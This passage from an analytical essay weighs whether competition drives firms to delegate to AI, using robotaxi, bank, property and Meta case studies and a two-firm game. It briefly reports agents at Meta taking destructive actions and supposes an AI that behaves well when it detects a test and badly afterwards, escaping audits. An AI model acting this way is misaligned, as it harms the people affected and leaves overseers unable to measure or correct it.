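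Waymo also had a safety reason to remove the driver. In the early 2010s, Google let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on freeways but needed a person ready to take over. Cameras recorded employees using their phones, putting on makeup and, in one case, sleeping. Google dropped the product and aimed for a car that needed no driver. The Uber crash later showed the danger of relying on someone whose attention has lapsed.

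### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

As of November 4, Waymo had about 4,000 cars and provided more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Two years earlier, it had provided about 100,000 a week. It plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, as Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing Semafor.

Waymo's service is still far from profitable. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Other Bets, the division of Alphabet (Google's parent company) that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. Waymo's own loss is not public, because the division includes other businesses. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February, and lenders gave it $5 billion in October. Waymo has an edge in growth and valuation, but no firm in this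 market has one in profit yet.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had 3, which is 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

These are the company's own calculations, though they rest on crash reports that the law requires it to file. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers'. The two studies count different crashes over different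 years, so the 95% and 68% figures could both be right.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars had the most trouble in 2026. It paused freeway rides in May, and in June it recalled more than 3,800 cars because they might drive into closed construction zones at speed, according to Dent (2026) in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Freeway rides resumed at the end of July. In November, a Waymo car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. California's DMV called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It also issued a second recall after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the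 Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

Waymo had to withdraw 4,488 cars from the freeway on the same day because they share software, so a fault in one car is present in all of them. A taxi company whose drivers each make their own mistakes would never have to do this. Delegating the driving to a single system lowered the ordinary crash rate but created a risk that the whole fleet would have to stop at once.

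Waymo's first freeway pause had a modest effect on ridership. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, estimates that Waymo gave about 288,000 rides a week in California in July and August, 9% fewer than in June, and then a record 357,000 in September. The pause began before June, so it can't fully explain the drop in July. Whatever caused the drop, the error on freeways didn't drive away customers on other roads.

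Waymo also keeps people involved. Its remote staff in California helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, about once every 200 miles. The rate was the same in the second quarter, so the staff's workload grows with the fleet.

Tesla's record is harder to assess. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the number of Tesla robotaxis at about 1,000 and opens a review of a petition alleging that the cars speed in school zones. The petition relies on three videos, and the agency hasn't decided whether to investigate further. According to *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, from the Turkish site Webtekno, four of the eight Cybercab crashes happened in driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less, and both crashes with injuries happened in tests with a driver on board.

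A count of crashes means little without the distance driven. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter, counting any contact. At that rate, a fleet would have four collisions in about 670,000 miles. If the Cybercabs drove much less than that, they crashed more often than Waymo's cars. A critical newsletter, Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), finds that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than the cars' mileage.

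### Did safety decide who won?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that Waymo's strong safety culture helped it win and that Cruise and Uber fell behind because they were careless. They write that market success went together with safety, and add, "We think that these correlations are causal." They cite Cruise's loss of its license as a major reason it fell behind.

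The comparison of Cruise with Waymo supports them. Both companies received the same permission in the same city on the same day, but Cruise lost it ten weeks later, after an accident. Over the next year, Waymo's weekly trips grew tenfold, according to McKay in *Waymo Secures $5.6 Billion to Expand Robotaxi Service Across U.S. Cities*. Cruise could not compete for those passengers. The accident and the suspension very likely contributed to Waymo's growth.

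Waymo may also have outlasted GM's robotaxi business because its owner, Alphabet, could afford to wait. Testing a car for years before selling many rides costs billions. GM also spent heavily, but it had to pay for new electric models at the same time. When it gave up on robotaxis, it cited the time and money needed to expand, as well as growing competition. A company as careful as Waymo with a poorer owner might have run out of money before it opened to the public. The effects of caution and money are hard to separate, because a good safety record also attracts investors. Waymo raised $5.6 billion two months before GM quit.

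Uber fits the safety explanation less well. The crash that killed Herzberg set its self-driving program back, but a year later, in April 2019, Toyota, Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund still invested $1 billion in the unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. Uber sold the unit 20 months after that, during the pandemic, when the company was losing money on its main business and cutting costs. It kept its place in the taxi market after giving up the program, and now sells rides in Waymo's cars in some cities.

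Better technology could explain both Waymo's safety and its success. Waymo started several years before Cruise and Uber, and its cars combine cameras with radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. If Waymo's cars simply drove better, they would have had fewer accidents and more customers even under reckless managers. Cruise's accident was partly a technical error. The software misjudged the collision and pulled the car over when it should have stayed still. But Cruise's managers then failed to make sure regulators knew about the dragging, and the DMV punished the company for that too. A more open company might have lost its permits for a shorter time.

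Narayanan and Kapoor give regulation "a small but helpful role", but the accidents suggest a larger one. Cruise stopped carrying passengers after October 2 because the state ordered it to, not because passengers abandoned it. Arizona stopped Uber's tests, and California took Waymo off the freeway. In each case a regulator made the company bear the consequences of a danger that fell mostly on other people in the road. If the state had lacked the power to suspend a license, Cruise might have continued to expand while Waymo tested. The cases therefore show that a careless firm can lose a market when an official can close the business within weeks, but they don't show that it would lose the market without a regulator.

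Waymo, the bolder firm, did take some business from firms that kept human drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports data from the company Gridwise showing that Uber and Lyft drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Other things changed in Los Angeles over the same period, so Waymo may not account for all of the decline. But this is a small-scale example of the fourth premise, and Waymo had fewer injury crashes than human drivers do.

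### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Two of the best-known reversals happened in customer service. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and cut the time to resolve a request from 11 minutes to less than 2.

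In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was hiring people again. He said it had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Many commentators took this as proof that AI had failed at customer service.

But Klarna kept the assistant. In late 2025, it said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. If those figures are right, Klarna automated more work after the supposed reversal than before it. The change was that customers could more easily reach a person. The mistake Siemiatkowski described was management's choice of what to measure. An assistant that closes a request in two minutes scores very well on speed, even if some customers gave up.

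No rival is similar enough to Klarna for a clean comparison. Affirm, its American competitor, has different products, markets and borrowers, so a difference in profit between the two would be almost no evidence of a chatbot's effect.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 call center jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this before Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologized, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the employees stay.

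The bank kept the voice bot, and nothing in the dispute showed that it gave callers wrong answers. The bot may have prevented some calls while the total rose for other reasons. Suppose a bank receives 50,000 calls a week, its bot starts resolving 2,000 of them, and demand then grows by 3,000. Staff would have 1,000 more calls to answer than before the bot, even though it works as promised. If managers had cut jobs because they expected 2,000 fewer calls, they would be short of staff.

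The case involved 45 jobs at a bank with about 50,000 employees. It made headlines around the world, but it could hardly have affected the bank's profit or led customers to switch to a competitor.

### Zillow and its rivals

Zillow, an American property website, lost far more. In 2018 it began to buy, repair and resell homes, using an algorithm to estimate prices. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it announced that it would stop buying, lay off about a quarter of its staff and write down the value of its homes by $304 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices were much harder to forecast than the company had expected.

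An algorithm that prices homes correctly on average can still lose money, because sellers decide which offers to accept. Suppose it values half of all homes $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, then for every 100 homes the company bids on, it buys 30 for too much and 10 for too little. It overpays by an average of $10,000 per home bought. Testing the algorithm on homes that had already sold would not reveal this problem.

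Zillow's managers added to the problem. According to The Wall Street Journal, they wanted to catch up with the market leader, Opendoor, so they raised the algorithm's offers to win more homes and limited how much pricing staff could change them. Zillow loosened its controls to grow under competitive pressure, which closely resembles the fourth premise. It grew for a few months and then left the market.

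How Zillow compares with its rivals depends on the period. Opendoor also used algorithms to price homes and bought even more of them than Zillow in the third quarter of 2021, but it had no comparable write-down that year. In December 2021, Opendoor seemed to have managed its algorithm better. A year later, as interest rates rose and house prices fell, Opendoor wrote down its homes by $573 million and lost $928 million in a single quarter. Offerpad, a smaller rival, also lost money in 2022.

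By then, Zillow's early exit looked fortunate. It had sold its homes before the worst of the fall. It still earned money from advertising and published automatic estimates of home values, but it no longer risked its own money on them. Competitors that priced more carefully in 2021 were still exposed to the same market in 2022, so firms may have erred more in entering the business than in how much autonomy they gave their algorithms.

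### Meta's plan to replace staff

The largest recent reversal was at Meta. In January 2026, its leaders drew up Project OT, a plan for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, which Reuters describes in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Executives considered shrinking many teams by up to 60%, with rounds of layoffs in May and November. AI tools would have run work processes "with minimal human oversight", according to The News International's *Meta's secret plan to cut 60% of some teams with AI* (2026).

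Meta laid off 10% of its employees on May 20. Hours earlier, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had called off planning for the November round of layoffs. Meta told Reuters that it had never planned to lay off 60% of the whole company, and that the scenarios included moving people to other jobs.

InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, includes some of Meta's internal figures. The last column below shows what they imply per new or improved feature that reached users.

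| Measure | Change over the year | Change per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to internal code | +220% | +135% |
| Features that reached users | +36% | – |
| Major incidents and possible data leaks | +40% | +3% |
| Staff time spent fixing them | +70% | +25% |

Meta's engineers and agents thus made more than twice as many code changes for each feature. Demirer and colleagues found a similar bottleneck among ordinary developers, and it evidently persists even at one of the world's richest software companies.

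Major incidents grew only slightly faster than features, so the number of incidents per feature barely rose. But incidents took longer to fix, and internal documents described uncontrolled agents taking destructive actions on a scale that a person would be unlikely to attempt. The incident count would not show whether a few incidents were much worse than any in the past.

These errors were only part of the reason for the reversal. Employees were furious, partly because Meta had installed software that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents. Some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its AI spending. Zuckerberg may have canceled the second round because the agents disappointed him, because he feared losing good engineers, or both. In January, his managers had planned the cuts around what agents might be able to do by November, which was an error of judgment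 however good the agents were.

Meta's code changes still more than tripled, and the 10% layoffs went ahead. It is also unclear which rival would count as cautious, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind also report using AI heavily for their own code, though with very different effects on their overall pace. Meta pulled back before any competitor could take its users, so the case is better evidence of the limits of agents in mid-2026 than of how markets treat firms that rely on them.

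### Where near-full automation won business

MYbank, a Chinese online bank linked to the financial technology company Ant Group, is a strong case on the other side. Since 2015, it has lent to small shops, farmers and street vendors under a rule it calls "310": three minutes to apply, one second to decide, and no human involvement. A machine-learning system decides each loan from the applicant's payment records and other data. By 2019, the bank had lent to about 16 million small businesses.

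In that year MYbank put its cost of handling a loan at about 3 yuan, compared with 2,000 yuan at a traditional bank. If a shopkeeper borrows 10,000 yuan for a year at 12% interest, the interest comes to 1,200 yuan. A traditional bank that spends 2,000 yuan on staff and paperwork loses 800 yuan even if the shopkeeper repays everything, so more careful loan officers could not make the loan profitable. MYbank has about 1,197 yuan left to cover its funding costs and bad loans.

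MYbank therefore won much of its business without taking it from rivals. Many of its borrowers could not have got a bank loan before, and MYbank didn't need to remove a human check that had been protecting them or the bank. The online retailer in Fang and colleagues' trials gained in the same way, by answering customers' questions that no employee had been answering.

The errors have not seriously harmed the bank so far. Bad loans rose from about 1.3% of its lending in 2019 to about 2.3% in 2024, a period that included a pandemic and a weak Chinese economy. That is a clear deterioration, but a bank charging these interest rates can survive it. The bank had its market largely to itself for several years, but large state-owned banks have since expanded their own lending to small firms with government encouragement, and they can raise money more cheaply.

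MYbank's system has unusual advantages. Its loans are small, so each mistake costs little. Borrowers repay or default within months, so the system gets plenty of feedback quickly. Ant's payment app, Alipay, supplies data that a rival can't easily buy. No one reviews individual loans, but the bank can limit their size, watch the default rate and tighten its rules when the rate rises. Like Waymo, MYbank delegates more than its rivals but keeps a good deal of oversight, in this case over the whole portfolio.

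### Early adopters that narrowed their use of agents

Newer cases involve AI agents. In September 2026, Fortune interviewed four companies that ranked among the highest for agent use in its survey. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, found that two had started too broadly. Salesforce, a software company, went from hundreds of agents to a few that it strongly expected to be useful. "We chased too much all at once and didn't have enough focus," said Andy White, who oversees the company's internal use of its own products. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents, then looked at whole business processes instead.

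Salesforce narrowed the range of its experiments, which is sensible when most of them fail. But using fewer agents doesn't necessarily mean giving AI less autonomy, and Salesforce's account doesn't show whether the agents it kept act with more supervision or less.

The mining company Freeport-McMoRan started with a narrow use of AI agents. It looked for high-volume work that took a lot of manual effort and depended on data that agents handle well. Its invoices fit because the price of each load depends on the by-products in it. Over six months, agents processed about $500 million in invoices for one product line. The company reports significant savings and plans to extend the system to other products.

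This is probably the best of the 2026 successes, but it isn't proof. The company estimated the savings itself and hasn't published a figure. Auditors check a company's total profit, but they don't usually certify how much of it came from an AI agent. Undercharging is also harder to detect than overcharging, because customers who are charged too little may not report it. If the agents undercharged by 0.2% on average, Freeport-McMoRan would lose $1 million on these invoices, possibly more than it saved on clerks. The company does set specific targets for each automated process, which may catch such errors if the targets include accuracy.

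Lazzaro's other example is Adobe, which used agents to rebuild the help desk for its more than 30,000 employees. Its managers stress measuring whether the work achieved anything beyond saving time. But Adobe and Salesforce both sell agents, and Fortune chose all four companies because they were advanced users, which excluded companies that had tried agents and abandoned them. None of the four accounts includes a rival that supervised its AI more closely and did worse.

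### What the winners and losers had in common

Among these firms, the amount of work handed to AI is a poor guide to which ones did well. Waymo and MYbank removed people from individual decisions more completely than Uber, Klarna or Commonwealth Bank did, and they have done better than most. The firms that got into trouble had usually expanded, or cut staff, before they knew how often the system would fail in the new conditions. Cruise entered new cities while its cars still had trouble with emergencies in San Francisco, Zillow bought homes faster than it could sell them, and Meta planned layoffs based on results its agents had not yet produced. Waymo's trouble on freeways fits this pattern, since they were the newest part of its service.

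Firms that reversed course also usually kept more automation than they had before the experiment, while restoring a few of the controls they had dropped. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank kept their systems, and GM moved Cruise's technology into work on driver assistance. Stories of "failed" automation therefore overstate how much control people regain.

However, a pattern in a few cases can't show that patience caused success. Even if caution made no difference, the most cautious of four robotaxi companies would finish first a quarter of the time. Hindsight also affects how people describe the companies. People call a company reckless after an accident, but they might have called the same company decisive if the pedestrian in San Francisco had fallen outside the car's path. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay four months after GM had given up on Cruise, when the winner was already clear.

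Labeling firms as bold or cautious before the results are known would be more convincing. This is possible with Tesla and Waymo, since both are expanding and Tesla's outcome is still open. If Tesla overtakes Waymo despite having more crashes per mile, the claim that safety decides this market will look much weaker. Waymo's plans complicate the test, because it may not be the cautious firm for much longer. It intends to grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, though it still lacks a fix for closed freeway lanes.

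## Whether a race can happen when boldness does not pay

In the competition argument, firms hand more decisions to AI because bold firms gain from it. Firms could also drop their checks when none of them ends up better off, so weak evidence for the argument's premises doesn't rule out a race. A simple game with two firms shows how this can happen.

### A game with two insurers

Two insurers each earn $10 million a year if both are cautious. If only one is bold, it takes business worth *g* from its rival. If both are bold, neither takes business from the other. Each bold firm also causes harm *h*. It pays a share *s* of that harm, and other people bear the rest.

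| | Rival is cautious | Rival is bold |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is cautious | 10 | 10 − *g* |
| Firm is bold | 10 + *g* − *s* × *h* | 10 − *s* × *h* |

In both columns, boldness changes the firm's profit by *g* − *s* × *h*. Boldness is therefore the better choice, whatever the rival does, when

*g* > *s* × *h*

Suppose that *g* is $3 million and *h* is $4 million. The firm's profit, in millions of dollars, is then:

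| Firm | Rival | Firm pays for all the harm (*s* = 1) | Firm pays for half (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 10 | 10 |
| Bold | Cautious | 9 | 11 |
| Cautious | Bold | 7 | 7 |
| Bold | Bold | 6 | 8 |

If firms pay for all the harm, each does better by staying cautious. A cautious firm loses $3 million when its rival is bold, but it would lose $4 million if it copied that rival. If firms pay for only half the harm, boldness is the more profitable choice, and each ends up with $8 million. Both would prefer the original $10 million, but a firm that returned to caution alone would lose another $1 million. Neither firm has an edge over the other, and their customers bear $4 million of harm.

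Firms that care mainly about beating each other may race even when they pay for all the harm. A lone bold firm then earns $9 million and its rival $7 million, so the bold firm is ahead but poorer than before. A manager whose bonus depends on outperforming competitors could find that attractive.

### Overestimated gains

Firms act on what they believe *g* to be. Suppose both insurers would pay for all the harm, and both believe boldness wins $5 million of business when it wins only $3 million. Each expects to gain $1 million from boldness, so both are bold and earn $6 million, the worst result in the table.

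The firms may never discover their mistake. If only one were bold, it would earn $9 million instead of the $11 million it expected, and would see that something was wrong. When both are bold, neither takes business from the other, so neither learns how much business a firm gains by being bold. Each still believes that returning to caution would cut its profit to $5 million, when its profit would actually rise to $7 million.

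People do make mistakes like this about AI. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and executives expect much larger gains than they have seen so far. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports an estimate by the research company Forrester that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects employers to quietly refill half of those jobs, abroad or at lower wages. An employer that gets the same work done for less money may have gained overall, even if the AI performed badly. The estimate also concerns replacing staff, which is different from checking AI less.

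One overconfident firm isn't enough to start a race. If firms pay for all the harm they cause, the best response to a bold rival is to stay cautious and accept the loss of business. The cautious firm will follow only if it becomes overconfident too, perhaps because it can see its rival's sales growing but can't see what the rival's errors cost.

### Gains that arrive before the harm

Suppose boldness earns an insurer $3 million now, but the insurer must pay for the full $4 million of harm in five years, once courts have ruled on the claims it wrongly refused. At an interest rate of 5%, that payment is worth about $3.1 million today, so caution is still slightly better. At 10%, it is worth about $2.5 million, and boldness is better. Firms that pay high interest therefore have more reason to be bold. A manager who expects to leave within three years may ignore the harm.

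Delay is more dangerous in industries with thin profits. An insurer that normally earns $10 million a year can lose $3 million of that to a bolder rival and wait for the rival's errors to come to light. An insurer that normally earns $2 million would run a $1 million annual deficit after the same loss, and might close before the courts ruled. The bold insurer would then have the market to itself, even if its strategy eventually cost more than it brought in.

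At Cruise and Zillow, the harm came within months of rapid expansion, but crashes and unsold houses are hard to miss. Wrongly refused claims can go unnoticed for years, and so can the loss of staff who know how to check them.

### When other people bear the harm

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor blame races to the bottom on firms' ability to make others bear the consequences of poor safety. Their historical examples are steamboats, mining, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. Customers and workers found it hard to judge how safe products and workplaces were. For example, a shopper could compare the prices of two cans of meat, but not the hygiene of the factories that packed them.

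Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the race ends once regulation makes firms pay for the harm, which in the game means raising *s*. With the figures above, firms stop profiting from boldness once they bear more than 75% of the harm, so the law doesn't have to make them pay for all of it. Making firms liable for damage raises *s* directly. Safety labels reduce *g* instead, because customers are less likely to switch to a firm they know to be careless.

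But regulation can take a long time to work. Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852 because boilers kept exploding. The essay lists historical races but doesn't describe how long each one lasted or what stopped it. It also doesn't compare them with industries where competition made products safer, so the list can't show how often competition makes products less safe.

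Firms face consequences for harm only if someone can trace it to them. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. It is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm made a particular teenager depressed, and in April 2025 they described the research on social media's harms as inconclusive. Meanwhile, TikTok put pressure on its competitors to fill their feeds with more recommendations. Transport has also had over a century to develop safety standards. In the early decades of the car, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

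An insurer's claims agent is more like social media than transport, because customers can't easily tell whether a refusal was a mistake. If wrong refusals cause $4 million of harm and customers successfully contest only a quarter of them, the insurer might pay just $1 million. Boldness would then be profitable if it won more than $1 million of business. For the same reason, an insurer that bears 40% of the cost of its errors would drop some reviewers who prevent more harm than they cost.

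Some harms are too large for a firm to pay for. A company worth $1 billion that causes $10 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, even under a perfect legal system. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a related exception to their optimism. A very large company that is careless with AI may eventually go out of business, but it could do catastrophic damage first.

*The AI Layoff Trap* extends this logic from two firms to many. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, the worker has less to spend, and every firm in the industry loses some sales. Suppose the replacement saves the firm $20,000 a year and costs the industry $30,000 in sales. A monopolist would keep the worker. If two equal firms shared the market, each would bear only $15,000 of the loss, so each would replace its worker even if it knew the other would do the same. An agreement to hold back would fail, because each firm would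 gain by breaking it. Among the policies the paper considers, only a tax on automation solves the problem.

In the paper's numerical example, firms in a highly competitive industry automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profit. But the example assumes that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products. Few workers spend that much, so the effect within most real industries would be much weaker. The model also counts lost sales as the harm, not accidents, so it explains why firms might replace too many people but not why they would stop checking what the AI does.

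### What investors reward

Managers may care about the share price as well as profit. If investors reward boldness with an amount *b*, a firm will be bold when *g* + *b* is greater than *s* × *h*. With the figures above, a reward of more than $1 million would start a race between firms that pay for all the harm they cause.

In February 2026 the payments company Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, as part of an overhaul built around AI. Its shares rose 25% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Jack Dorsey’s Block to cut nearly half its workforce in AI overhaul* (2026). *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Dorsey, Block's chief executive, predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year. Some observers suspected that Block was using AI as an excuse for ordinary cost-cutting,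 according to Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026). Even if they were right, executives at other companies could have concluded that investors reward such announcements, because the shares rose before anyone could know whether the AI would do the work.

But Block was an exception. Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, and his colleagues analyzed hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies. Ma writes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that share prices hardly moved on average when companies announced AI layoffs. The reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases.

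A count by the broadcaster CNBC is weak evidence that investors punish such layoffs. Of 23 large companies that had linked layoffs to AI, 13 were trading below their announcement-day price on May 15, 2026, according to the newsletter Briefs. Those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average. If the other ten had risen by about a third, the average change for all 23 would be zero. The price changes also reflect months of other news about each company, and the count doesn't compare these companies with similar ones that made no such announcement.

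Talking about AI earns companies a small reward that doesn't last. In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) studied 721 US companies outside the technology industry from 2016 to 2024, comparing what managers said about AI in earnings calls with the share of employees who worked on AI. An increase of one standard deviation in AI talk went with a 0.2% higher stock return over three days, but a 1.9% lower return within a year. The same increase in AI staff went with a 9.3% higher return over 12 months.

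Companies that talked more about AI also tended to hire more AI staff, because larger and better-funded companies did more of both. But an increase in a company's talk about AI did not predict more AI hiring afterwards. After ChatGPT's release, talk about AI rose most at companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price. Companies also talked more about AI just before selling new shares, when investors rewarded such talk roughly seven times as much as at other times.

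Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found a similar pattern among Chinese companies. Those that exaggerated their use of AI the most had unusually high returns for three to six months, then unusually low ones over six to twelve months. Long-term investors were better at spotting the exaggeration, partly because they visited the companies. In both studies, investors rewarded AI claims for a while and then corrected themselves. However, both report correlations, and Li's measure could miss companies that buy AI from a vendor instead of hiring specialists.

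This gives managers a reason to exaggerate, but not necessarily to remove checks. If an insurer can earn the investors' reward by announcing a bold AI program while its clerks still check every claim, it will do better than one that drops the checks and pays for the resulting harm.

However, the announcement may mislead the insurer's rivals as well as its investors. Michael Ni, an analyst at Constellation Research, told the newsletter The Daily Upside that chief executives have to show investors they are not falling behind. He said a company that falls behind a competitor in learning to use AI may never catch up. A firm that believes its rivals' exaggerated claims will overestimate *g* and may drop checks that those rivals have quietly kept.

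### The AI Futures Project's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to be slow to rely on AI where mistakes are costly. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disagreed in mid-2025. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative users, such as hospitals, when the most aggressive ones would set the pace. It cites studies in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use bypassed the institutions where people worked. In a footnote on a study in which AI slowed programmers down, the group adds that if even harmful AI spreads this fast, useful AI will spread faster.

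The group also expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable as a result. Better AI would make delegation profitable in more cases. In the game, it could do so by reducing *h*. Suppose firms pay for all the harm, and *h* falls from $4 million to $2.5 million. Boldness now pays, so both firms become bold, taking a risk they avoided when AI was less safe. Economists call this risk compensation. As a result, each firm earns $7.5 million instead of $10 million, and the total harm rises from zero to $5 million.

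The best answer to the AI Futures Project is that AI will keep improving, but most of the project's examples involve advice rather than delegation. In one, a doctor types in a treatment plan and asks the AI whether he has missed anything. He still makes the decision, with a check he didn't have before. A whole profession could adopt AI this way within a year without handing over any decisions. Some lawyers did rely on AI without checking its work, and cited cases that did not exist. But they had to admit it publicly, so they suffered some of the harm themselves.

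The most aggressive users set the pace for others only if cautious users lose by not following them. If a bold law firm wins some clients but its mistakes cost more than those clients are worth, other firms have no reason to copy it. Fast adoption doesn't show that *g* is greater than *s* × *h*.

The claim that better AI makes delegation profitable is harder to dispute, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable than those of mid-2025. But if delegation is profitable because AI makes fewer costly errors, firms give up less protection when they delegate. The firms in the example became poorer only because boldness did nothing except move customers between them. If boldness also cut each firm's costs by $3 million, both would earn $10.5 million, more than when both were cautious. Firms could also delegate individual decisions and still audit the results, as MYbank does with its loans.

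This answer is less convincing if firms can't measure the harm. An AI system might behave well whenever it detects a test and badly afterwards, so a firm would underestimate *h* and drop checks that it needed. The AI Futures Project expects controls such as audits to help while AI is close to human ability, but not to contain systems far beyond it. Its forecast also depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, which have different incentives from an insurer. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

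### When customers reward reliable autonomy

Giving AI more autonomy can also pay without causing a race to the bottom. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million on testing and monitoring its AI. The AI settles most claims within minutes, without human review, and causes no harm. Customers like the speed and trust the firm's record, so it wins $3 million of business from its rival. It earns $12 million and the rival earns $7 million. If the rival copies both the AI and the testing, each firm earns $9 million. Competition has given customers faster service and forced both firms to spend more on safety.

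This depends on whether customers can tell good AI from bad. If they can't, the rival could win its customers back with an untested system and save the $1 million. If it paid for only a fifth of the $4 million harm, it would earn $9.2 million, slightly more than it would with careful testing. The careful firm would then have a reason to stop testing too.

Waymo comes closest to the good outcome, because passengers and regulators can judge its record from the crash reports it has to file. In aviation, regulators have held AI to existing safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to regulators' power to penalize companies. An airline therefore can't easily gain an advantage by using less reliable AI than its competitors.

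Even when customers can see a safety problem, they don't always act on it. When Ford sold seat belts as an optional extra in the 1950s, few buyers chose them. After an update in July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", yet according to the AI Futures Project, millions of people went on trusting its answers. Insurance customers, by contrast, can rarely find out how often a company wrongly refuses claims. If a regulator audited a sample of refusals at each insurer and published the error rates, a careful insurer could use its record to win business.
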